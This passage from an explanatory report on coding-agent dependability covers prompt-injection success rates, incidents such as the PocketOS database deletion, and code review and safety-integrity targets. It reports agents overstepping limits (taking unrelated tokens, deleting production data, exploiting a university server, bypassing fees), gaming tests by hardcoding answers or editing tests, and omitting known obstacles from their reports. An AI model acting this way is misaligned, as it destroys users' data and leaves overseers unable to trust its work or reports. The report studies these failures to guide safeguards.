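| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 did better on this benchmark than any earlier Claude model. Training can evidently reduce the risk a great deal, but models do not automatically become more resistant as they improve in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was hardly more resistant than its predecessor.

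Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found few failures when the attack came directly through the chat but more when it came through tools and outside content. A coding agent gets most of its text from tools and outside content.

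The strength of the attacker matters as much as the number of attempts. A fixed list of old attacks mostly tests whether a model has learned to resist those attacks. An adaptive attacker provides a stricter test. Anthropic describes one of its adaptive attackers as a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment. Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 in coding tests with an adaptive attacker and 200 attempts per scenario.

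### From one attempt to many

These rates are low, but a low rate is a weak guarantee against someone who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the 0.2% that Anthropic measured for Opus 5, the formula gives:

- about 3% for 15 attempts
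- about 63% for 500 attempts
- about 95% for 1,500 attempts

The measured rate for 15 attempts was 2.0%, so the formula overestimates the attacker's chances, probably because attempts are not independent. Attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost always fail in others. The computer-use results for Opus 4.6 show this more clearly. Starting from 17.8%, the formula reaches 78.6% after only eight attempts, whereas the real attacker needed 200. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker less than the formula predicts, but in that test they still more than quadrupled the chance of success.

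An attacker who doesn't care which company it compromises can also move on from the ones that resist. If 100 companies ran agents as vulnerable as Opus 5 was on the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker who made 15 attempts against each could expect to succeed against two of them (100 × 2.0% = 2), whether or not the attempts were independent. Novee's count of similarly configured projects suggests that 100 targets is plausible.

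Even a measured rate of zero does not rule out risk. If 2.3% of all possible browser scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Test scenarios are also not a random sample of attacks, because attackers look for what the testers missed. By contrast, the 1,500th SQL injection attempt against a correctly written parameterised query is no more likely to succeed than the first.

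The owner of a system may notice an attacker who has to try hundreds of times. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. But they can do much of that refining elsewhere. Noma developed GitLost on its own projects, with the same agent that GitHub's customers use, and an attacker who did the same would appear in a victim's logs only once the attack was ready.

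## Do coding agents stay within the authority they are given?

Coding agents usually stay within their authority, but they sometimes exceed it even when nobody is attacking them, often to finish a task after hitting an obstacle. They also destroy data by accident when a command affects more than anyone expected. In both cases, the damage depends heavily on whether the people around the agent have followed norms that engineers developed to contain human mistakes.

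### Ability and authorisation

Suppose the shop asks an agent to find out why some invoices show the wrong total. Besides least privilege, four norms limit what can go wrong:

- *Separation of test from production* means the agent works on a copy, with passwords that don't open the live system.
- *Safe defaults* mean that when nobody has specified otherwise, the system takes the harmless option, such as keeping deleted data for a week.
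- *Confirmation before irreversible acts* means that a person who understands the consequences has to agree first.
- *Independent backups* are copies that survive whatever destroys the original.

NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, contains versions of most of these. Its enhancements include testing changes in a separate environment, storing critical backups away from the operational system, and requiring two people to approve the destruction of a backup.

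An agent is *able* to do whatever its accounts, keys and file permissions allow, but it is *authorised* to do only what a responsible person has approved for the task. That approval is often just a sentence in the prompt, while the credentials are ones that someone set up earlier for other purposes.

Docker's *coding agent horror stories the rm rf incident* describes a case from early 2026 in which an agent exceeded its permission. The investor Nick Davidov used Anthropic's Cowork agent to tidy his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a reason to collect such stories, but the distinction between what an agent is permitted to do and what it is able to do doesn't depend on this one.

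People also leave the limits of an authorisation unclear. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction to monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

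The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes before customers see them. It found that some credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

The agent needed an access token to delete a volume. It searched the files and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway did not limit tokens to particular operations or environments, so this one could also delete production storage. Crane writes that PocketOS didn't know this and got no warning when it created the token.

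The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control its services. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production data, without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds. Railway stored each volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were.

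| What happened | Norm broken | Who broke it | Would keeping this norm alone have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent set out to delete storage without asking | Confirmation before irreversible acts | Agent | Yes |
| The agent could read a token unrelated to its task, and used it | Least privilege | Customer, for leaving the token within reach; agent, for using it | Yes, unless it had found another token |
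| A token made for managing domains could delete volumes | Least privilege | Infrastructure provider | Yes |
| Work in staging reached production storage | Separation of test from production | Provider and customer | Yes, for the production data |
| One request deleted the volume at once | Safe defaults and confirmation | Provider | Yes, if a person had to confirm or the deletion was reversible |
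| The backups were on the same volume | Independent backups | Provider and customer | It would not have prevented the outage, but recent data would have survived |

A confirmation step at the provider might not stop an agent, because an agent can easily fill in a box that asks for the volume's name. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent to somebody's phone.

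The agent's own breach differs from the others because the only safeguards against it were written instructions. Cursor, in its built-in instructions, and PocketOS, in its project rules, had both told the agent to be careful, but as Crane points out, such instructions are advisory. A token limited to managing domains would have blocked the deletion whatever the model produced.

Crane blames the vendors more than PocketOS, and he had already contacted lawyers when he published the post. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. His criticisms of Railway are specific and mostly convincing. But PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it and kept no recent backup elsewhere, although Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

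Both Crane and Railway said by the end of April that the data was back, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). In dependability terms, PocketOS mainly suffered an availability failure, though its customers spent a weekend reconstructing bookings by hand.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as a confession, and the phrase appeared in headlines, but the reply does not establish the cause. The model produced it by continuing a context that included the deletion, the rules and Crane's question, but no record of the calculations inside the network that had led to the deletion. An apology for guessing would have been a likely continuation whatever the cause. The agent also overstated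 the breach, because the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands to *git*, the version control program, and it deleted the volume without using git.

Anthropic's earlier observations of the same model are better evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's report on Opus 4.6, which mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use, as well as risky actions taken without asking for permission. The PocketOS incident fits both descriptions.

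Nine months earlier, in July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent on Replit, a platform for building applications, had deleted his project's live database after he told it to make no changes. Here too, only a written instruction prohibited changes, and the agent was working directly on live data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

### Commands that reach too far

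In September 2026, a developer lost 48,218 working files while Claude Code was making 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data. The developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went well, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The eleventh involved replacing an old test copy with a new one.

The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that point to another folder. These pointed to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent wrote a script to delete the old copy and designed it not to follow symbolic links, another kind of pointer. Windows treats junctions differently, so the script followed them and deleted live files. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. It also destroyed the project's local version history, and the developer had no copy on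 another machine.

The agent's job included deleting the old test copy. If it had asked for permission, the developer would probably have agreed, because neither of them knew which files the command would reach. Asking would have helped only if the agent had first listed the files it was about to delete and someone had questioned why there were over 55,000. Fully separating the test copy from the live files would have worked better, since the copy was full of pointers to them. With an independent backup, the accident would have been only a nuisance. All these details come from one person's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, though the mechanism is plausible.

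Other accidents follow the same pattern. Docker describes a November 2025 case in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When the agent later tried to delete the folder, the command line interpreted the tilde as the user's home directory. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports that OpenAI's agent deleted about 240 GB outside the project it was working on. The user had earlier moved several standard Windows folders to another drive.

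*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July accident in which a coding agent erased a website's live database. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems. The agent used a tool that compares two versions of a database's structure, and that empties a scratch database before using it. The agent mistakenly gave the tool the address of the live database as the scratch one, and all 22 tables were lost. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources, and the site was only a personal project. Antipov attributes the accident to the access as much as to the model, since the agent could run dangerous commands on live data with no restricted account and no approval step.

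Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, because many come from not knowing some detail of Windows or a database tool. But nobody knows every such detail, and an agent can run a command before anyone has looked at it.

### Working around obstacles

PocketOS's agent worked around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts similar cases from the company's own tests and daily work into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting past a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool.

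Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an example in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used the flaw to run commands there, and finished the calculation.

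In another case, Claude Mythos 5 needed public records for a task, and the local government that held them charged a fee. The government's online map sent working access tokens to every visitor's browser, and the model used them to query the server directly. The tokens let anyone read the records, but only people who paid were authorised to. Many programmers would probably have done the same, though far fewer would have broken into a university's server to complete a calculation.

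Some of the cases involved no obstacle. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. As in the junctions accident, the model was wrong about what its action would do. The same model also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder while generating example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions for that task prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

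Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It noted that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Training may explain the persistence. Du recounts a colleague's story in which Claude Opus 4.5 found that a library lacked a feature it needed. Without asking, the agent copied the library, changed the copy, published the change to the library's main branch and reinstalled the modified library. Du points out that early agents gave up too easily, and suggests that training to correct this taught later models never to stop. A training environment that rewards only finished tasks does not reward an agent for correctly stopping to ask. Anthropic seems to agree with Du at least in part, since it is repairing or removing training environments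 that encourage Claude to get around restrictions.

### How often it happens

These incidents don't show how common such behaviour is, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an uneventful session. People also sometimes blame an agent for something it didn't do. One developer publicly blamed Claude Code for repeatedly discarding unsaved work, but later found that their own tool had been resetting the folder.

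Measured rates vary widely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists several, along with figures for older models. The hacking exercise in the last row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), about a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| What was measured | Model | Rate |
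|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in Claude Code tests, with the start of the model's output already written | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40–48% |
| The same tests | Claude Mythos Preview | 18–25% |
| Circumvention of restrictions, in monitored outputs | Claude Mythos Preview | Under 0.01% |
| Unsanctioned actions in a hacking exercise, per run | Claude Mythos 5 | 21% (9 of 43) |

The high rates come from unusual situations, and neither is a good estimate for ordinary programming. In the Claude Code tests, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's output and the model continued from there. In AISI's exercise, the model's task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. It had real internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models.

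The low rate, by contrast, understates how readily an agent circumvents restrictions, because most of its outputs don't involve any. Suppose one output in 1,000 runs into a restriction, and the agent works around 5% of those (these numbers are invented). The rate over all outputs would be 0.005%, which sounds negligible, but an engineer who worked around one restriction in 20 would soon be fired. The share of restrictions that an agent respects is more useful but much harder to measure, because someone first has to identify every occasion on which the agent could have broken one.

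Even a low rate of circumvention adds up across many actions. Anthropic's economic researchers found that a typical Claude Code session has about four prompts from the user, and that each prompt sets off an average of about ten actions, and sometimes over 100. People make about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A team of 50 developers who each run five sessions a day would set off about 10,000 actions a day. If each action counts as one output, a rate of 0.01% would mean about one circumvention a day. This is an upper limit, and most of these circumventions would probably be as harmless as a shortened link.

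Severe cases seem to be much rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found four incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all already known to Anthropic, and no others of similar severity. All four happened in tests where Claude had been told, wrongly, that it was in a simulation without internet access. These figures don't give a usable rate, because many of the transcripts came from sessions in which the model could not have reached anyone else's systems. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

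Tests may exaggerate the problem for some models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six behaved worse in the tests, whereas a model that recognises a test and tries to look good would probably behave better in it.

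Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and the effect depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill may treat a warning as part of the puzzle. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their output. The tests are still useful for choosing between models, since OpenAI reports that models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use.

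OpenAI also has other agents search for failures by repeatedly changing the task until something goes wrong. These audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Because the agents keep searching until they find a failure, the audits show that such failures can happen, but not how often.

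### Human engineers make similar mistakes

People also delete the wrong database. In January 2017, a GitLab engineer trying to repair a standby copy of the company's database ran the deletion command on the live server by mistake. He stopped it within a second or two, but it had already removed nearly all of about 300 GB. GitLab's regular backups were not working, and the company recovered only because the engineer had happened to make a copy six hours earlier. As at PocketOS, separation and backups had both failed before the deletion.

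No one seems to have measured how often human engineers exceed their authority, so the rates for agents can't be compared with a human rate. Few employers test their staff by leaving an administrator's token where they will find it. Accidents caused by misjudging what a command will affect look much the same whether a person or an agent runs it. Searching unrelated files for a token and then using it to delete storage looks less like a typical human mistake, since an engineer who did that would know that someone might ask why. Agents also work faster, which leaves less time to interrupt them.

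A month after GitLab's accident, an engineer at Amazon mistyped a command meant to take a few storage servers out of service. The command removed far more, and many websites went down for hours. Amazon then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot reduce their number below a minimum. The minimum applies to any command the tool receives, including one from an agent.

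## Do review, testing and audit still work when a model writes the code?

Review, testing and audit still catch many faults in code that models write. They catch fewer when the same model also writes the tests, reviews the change and reports on its own work, because engineers designed these checks to compare one party's work with another's.

### The norms for checking a change

Suppose the shop decides that customers may see only their own invoices. Before anyone relies on the code to meet this requirement, engineers expect each other to follow four norms:

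- *Independent review* means that someone other than the author reads each change before it enters the product.
- *Independent testing* means that whoever writes the tests works from the requirement, not from the code.
- *Traceability* means that each requirement has links to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.
- *Accountability* means that records show who made each change, who approved it and why.

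An auditor could then start from the invoice rule and find the ownership check, the test that logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice, and the names of the two engineers responsible. A rule with no link to any test would stand out. If a developer instead asks an agent for "a page that shows invoices", nobody has written the rule down, so the auditor has no rule to start from.

### How people review generated code

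Researchers know more about how people look at generated code than about how many of its flaws they find. In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an early AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. On one database task, 36% of those with the assistant left their code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. The participants were writing code and had not been appointed to review it, but anyone who accepts a model's suggestion has in effect reviewed it, and many participants missed a well-known mistake.

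*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people read code differently when they believe a model wrote it. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. People had written all the code, but a label attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so any difference in how they read it came from the label and not from the code.

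Reviewers spent longer on the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. However, their eyes jumped just as far between resting points. People who read closely make shorter jumps, so the researchers interpret this as no change in thoroughness. They didn't measure how many of the planted faults the reviewers found, so it isn't clear whether the extra time helped. An earlier study they cite found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had written the patch. This makes sense if a person wrote the tests, but is risky if the model wrote them too.

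Reviewers may also run out of time. Suppose a colleague needs half an hour to review what an engineer writes in a day (an invented figure). If the engineer's output grows 45-fold, as Anthropic reported for its own staff, reviewing a day's work with the same care would take more than 22 hours. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) includes complaints from open-source maintainers who feel overwhelmed by generated contributions. These complaints don't measure the workload, but they come from people who have to deal with it. In *Challenges to Using Large Language Models in Code Generation and Repair* (Pasquale, Sabetta and colleagues, 2025), d'Amorim points out that even a small patch can take more work to review than to write.

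### What a maintainer would merge

Reviewers have less to catch when the code that reaches them is better. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's change. More than 20 experienced open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria include things a request usually leaves out, such as following the project's conventions, writing tests that catch bugs, and fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

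Some criteria are blocking, and a solution that fails any of these scores zero. Other solutions receive a weighted score. These were the results in October:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A score is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, but because no solution can score above 100%, Opus 5.5 must have passed all the blocking criteria on at least 45.5% of tasks, and probably on more. The best models therefore often produce changes that a demanding maintainer would accept, but not often enough for anyone to skip review.

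There is no human score for comparison, and people might not do well either. Cognition's checks often found overlooked cases in the changes the projects had merged, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution now differs from the original. One automated check found a security vulnerability in a project's own code.

### Models as reviewers

A company that can't hire enough reviewers may ask a model to review code changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each of which introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and developers had found the other half later. The reviewing agent saw the project as it was at the time and was not told that there was a bug.

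The five most important comments from the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. On average, its review of each change cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Adding the bugs that human reviewers caught raises the total to 82.1%.

That total is a calculation, because nobody had people and agents review the changes together. Their mistakes overlap, since Opus 5 missed 35.8% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and 20.4% of those they had caught. If its chance of finding a bug had been the same in both groups, the total would have been about 86%. The benchmark doesn't include bugs that nobody has ever found, which are probably harder for both people and agents.

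Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large private codebases at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the rest of the system. The shop's ownership check also requires such knowledge if the rule about who may see an invoice is in another file or isn't written down.

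Human reviewers were also better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at spotting severe bugs. This is a reason to use both, but combining them does not necessarily help. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's review comments drew expert developers' attention to the wrong places. The developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

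Most of these results concern code that people wrote. For generated code, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained as critics caught more bugs than unaided people did. But a high detection rate can come with many false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often conclude that correct code fails to meet its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Developers who get many false alarms may well start dismissing warnings without reading them.

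### One model in several jobs

Suppose 20 of every 100 invoice functions lack the ownership check, and a reviewer overlooks 20% of missing checks on average. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the author's, four faulty functions get through. If the reviewer overlooks the check in exactly the situations where the author forgot it, all 20 get through. The reviewer's average is the same in both cases, but the number of faulty functions that get through depends on how often the reviewer misses the faults this particular author makes.

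A model can be expected to miss faults in its own code because the copy that writes the code and the copy that reviews it learned from the same data and may misunderstand the task in the same way. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how a shared misunderstanding defeats testing. If a model takes "customers can view invoices" to mean all invoices, it writes code that shows all of them and a test that expects all of them, so the code passes despite the misreading. A second agent can pick up the same mistake if it reads the first agent's code or tests before writing its own.

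Tests can also be too narrow when the model has interpreted the requirement correctly. It may write the ownership check but never test it, because its tests cover only the intended behaviour. The code is correct, but no test will fail if a later change removes the check.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that a reviewer without a specification can only compare the code with itself, and so can't discover that it consistently does the wrong thing. This applies to human reviewers too, though a colleague at the shop would probably know that customers shouldn't see each other's invoices.

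People don't make mistakes independently either. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Using two people reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them, so the practical question is whether two copies of a model share more errors than two people do.

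Several measurements suggest that models share many of their mistakes. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, picking among the three wrong answers at random would give 33%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. Switching to another company's model therefore reduces the overlap, but perhaps by less as models improve. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the percentages don't carry over to code.

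Repeating the work with the same model doesn't remove shared errors either. Some systems generate several tests and keep the ones that agree. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* found that wrong tests cluster on particular problems, and that agreement between separate attempts does not expose them. The records do not show whether the wrong tests on a problem all contain the same error, but a team that counts agreement as evidence will sometimes count one mistake several times.

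Models have scored better at reviewing their own code than the argument from shared errors would suggest. In a security review test in *Broken by Default* (2026), models were given 89 pieces of their own code that an automated prover had shown to be vulnerable, and they identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. They could evidently detect many weaknesses that they had not avoided when writing the code, which agrees with the large effect of security reminders on LSCBench. But every sample was vulnerable, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. Judging how well the models review code therefore also requires their false-alarm rate.

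*Self-Correction Bench* (2025), by contrast, found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when somebody else presented them. This blind spot averaged 64.5%. Inserting a word that usually introduces a correction, such as "wait", reduced it by 89.3%. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were not specifically about code. The two results may be compatible, because *Broken by Default* handed the code back in a new request, as if it came from outside. A fresh review session is therefore probably better than asking the model to check its work as it goes.

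It takes little effort to separate the sessions and give the tester the written requirement without the code. Using a model from another developer adds some independence, and LSCBench suggests this helps, since it found that different models secure different tasks. For a few important rules, such as who may see an invoice, a person can write the tests. An extra reviewing agent isn't always the best use of money. Kadam found that a reviewer agent generally did no better than using the same number of calls to generate several versions and keeping the best-rated one.

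### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A model can also make a test pass without doing what the test is supposed to check. If a test expects a total of 120 for invoice 1001, the model can write a function that returns 120 whenever the invoice number is 1001. It can also change the expected total in the test, or mark the test as one to skip. In each case the developer sees no failed tests.

The likely explanation is training. If a model is rewarded when the tests pass, training reinforces any method of passing them, including methods its developers never wanted. The problem extends beyond tests. Kadam's review of 628 studies found that techniques that optimise a single automatic measure invite gaming. Some produced repairs that satisfied a code scanner but not human reviewers, and others trained models to write trivial code with nothing to criticise.

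In 2025, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built ImpossibleBench to measure how often models violate their instructions to pass tests. The tests in its programming tasks contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. Leading models of the time often passed. They passed less often when they could not edit the tests, and hardly ever when they could not see them.

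The shop could let the agent propose changes to tests but require a person to approve them separately from the code. Banning these changes would be too strict, because tests contain mistakes and go out of date. The shop could also keep some tests where the agent can't read them. Hidden tests would catch special cases like the one for invoice 1001, because they would use another number.

### Obstacles missing from the report

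Developers who don't have time to read a change often read the agent's summary instead. Suppose the shop's agent can't run the ownership test because a file of sample customers is missing. If it reports only that it has finished the invoice page, the developer will reasonably assume that the test passed, even though nobody has checked whether the code is correct.

OpenAI found more omissions of this kind in the models it released in November 2026. According to the company's safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The difference appeared in two tests, where the obstacles included missing files. OpenAI writes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that new instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

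These instructions are only a partial remedy. They are part of Codex, so a company that runs the same model in another agent has to write its own, and they make an honest report more likely but don't guarantee it. OpenAI does treat inaccurate reports as a serious defect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company dropped its plan to release an earlier model in October, partly because the model sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had and hadn't done.

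A second model may not notice the omission. Yang and colleagues found cases where review agents trusted a misleading description of a change. The agents also rarely ran code, and even Opus 5 did so in fewer than one in ten steps. It is safer to take the facts from a source the author doesn't control. If the shop's build server runs the required tests itself and blocks the change if any did not run, it will detect the missing file, whatever the agent wrote about the change.

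### What a commit record can establish

Auditors rely heavily on commits, each of which has an author, a date and a message. When an agent works under a developer's account, all three can be correct and still leave the auditor's questions unanswered.

| Part of the record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name | The name set on the machine that made the commit | Whether a person or an agent wrote the code |
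| Digital signature | Something with access to the key signed exactly this content | Whether the key's owner knew about it |
| Approval from a second account | That account approved the change | Whether anybody read the change |
| Message | The stated reason for the change | What the developer asked for, and whether the reason is true |
| Line naming an agent as co-author | An agent probably contributed | How much it wrote; if the line is absent, an agent may still have written everything |

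Giving the agent its own account lets an investigator see who acted. To find out why, the investigator also needs records of the request, the model version, the files the agent read and the commands it ran. With these, the shop could tell whether an ownership check is missing because the request was vague or because the model ignored a clear one. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute, as the supposed confession at PocketOS showed. The records also need protection because they may contain passwords and customer data.

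The prompt is also useful before anything goes wrong. The labels in Khojah and colleagues' experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. Keeping the prompt with the commit restores some of the traceability that a team loses when it replaces written requirements with conversations.

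### Disclosure and senior sign-off

Open-source projects have adopted different rules for AI-generated code. The Linux kernel accepts code written with AI tools. Each kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line in which the contributor certifies the right to submit it, and the kernel's guidance forbids AI agents from adding this line. A person must review the code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it. An "Assisted-by" line names the tool and the model. In 2024, Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions, and NetBSD, another operating system, began requiring prior written approval for them.

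A ban is hard to enforce, because reviewers often can't tell whether a model wrote a piece of code, and the contributors most likely to ignore the rule are also unlikely to admit it. Disclosure also depends on honesty, but it is easier for an honest contributor to comply with. Judging by the label in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, disclosure may not improve reviews much. It is more useful later, if a model is found to often write code that accepts forged signatures, because maintainers can then search for the model's name and re-examine those changes first.

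Companies can also decide who must approve a change. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed parts of the report and said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. Such a rule makes a named person with relevant experience responsible for each change, which disclosure alone does not. In *Challenges to Using Large Language Models in Code Generation and Repair*, Spring notes that a model cannot take responsibility for maintaining a product, so somebody at the company has to.

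Senior engineers are few and may not have time to read everything they sign. An article by Pasquale and colleagues includes a proposal to match supervision to the task, so that simple work on non-critical software gets little and large changes to critical software get much more. In the same article, Rashid warns that reliance on tools erodes skills, which would eventually leave fewer people able to give a meaningful sign-off. Limiting the size of each change would help the people who approve it. In Yang and colleagues' data, the odds that an agent found a bug fell by about 41% for each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. Earlier studies found that people also review large changes less effectively.

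## Can a system that contains a model meet dependability targets?

A system that contains a language model can meet a demanding dependability target if a simpler, independent part keeps the system safe when the model is wrong. Showing that the model alone meets such a target is much harder. Testing would take too long, as it does for any complex software, and a model lacks the traceable design that safety engineers rely on when testing falls short.

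### How safety engineers set a target

In industrial safety, targets usually come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

Suppose a safety function in a chemical plant closes a tank's inlet valve when the pressure gets too high. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that engineers divide the rate of accidents they can tolerate by the rate at which they expect to need the function. If the pressure gets too high once every two years, and the company tolerates one burst tank in 1,000 years, the function may fail on at most one demand in 500, which puts it at SIL 2.

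This method suits functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year. For functions it needs more often or all the time, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The instrument maker PR electronics lists the bands as follows.

| Level | On demand: probability of failure per demand | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
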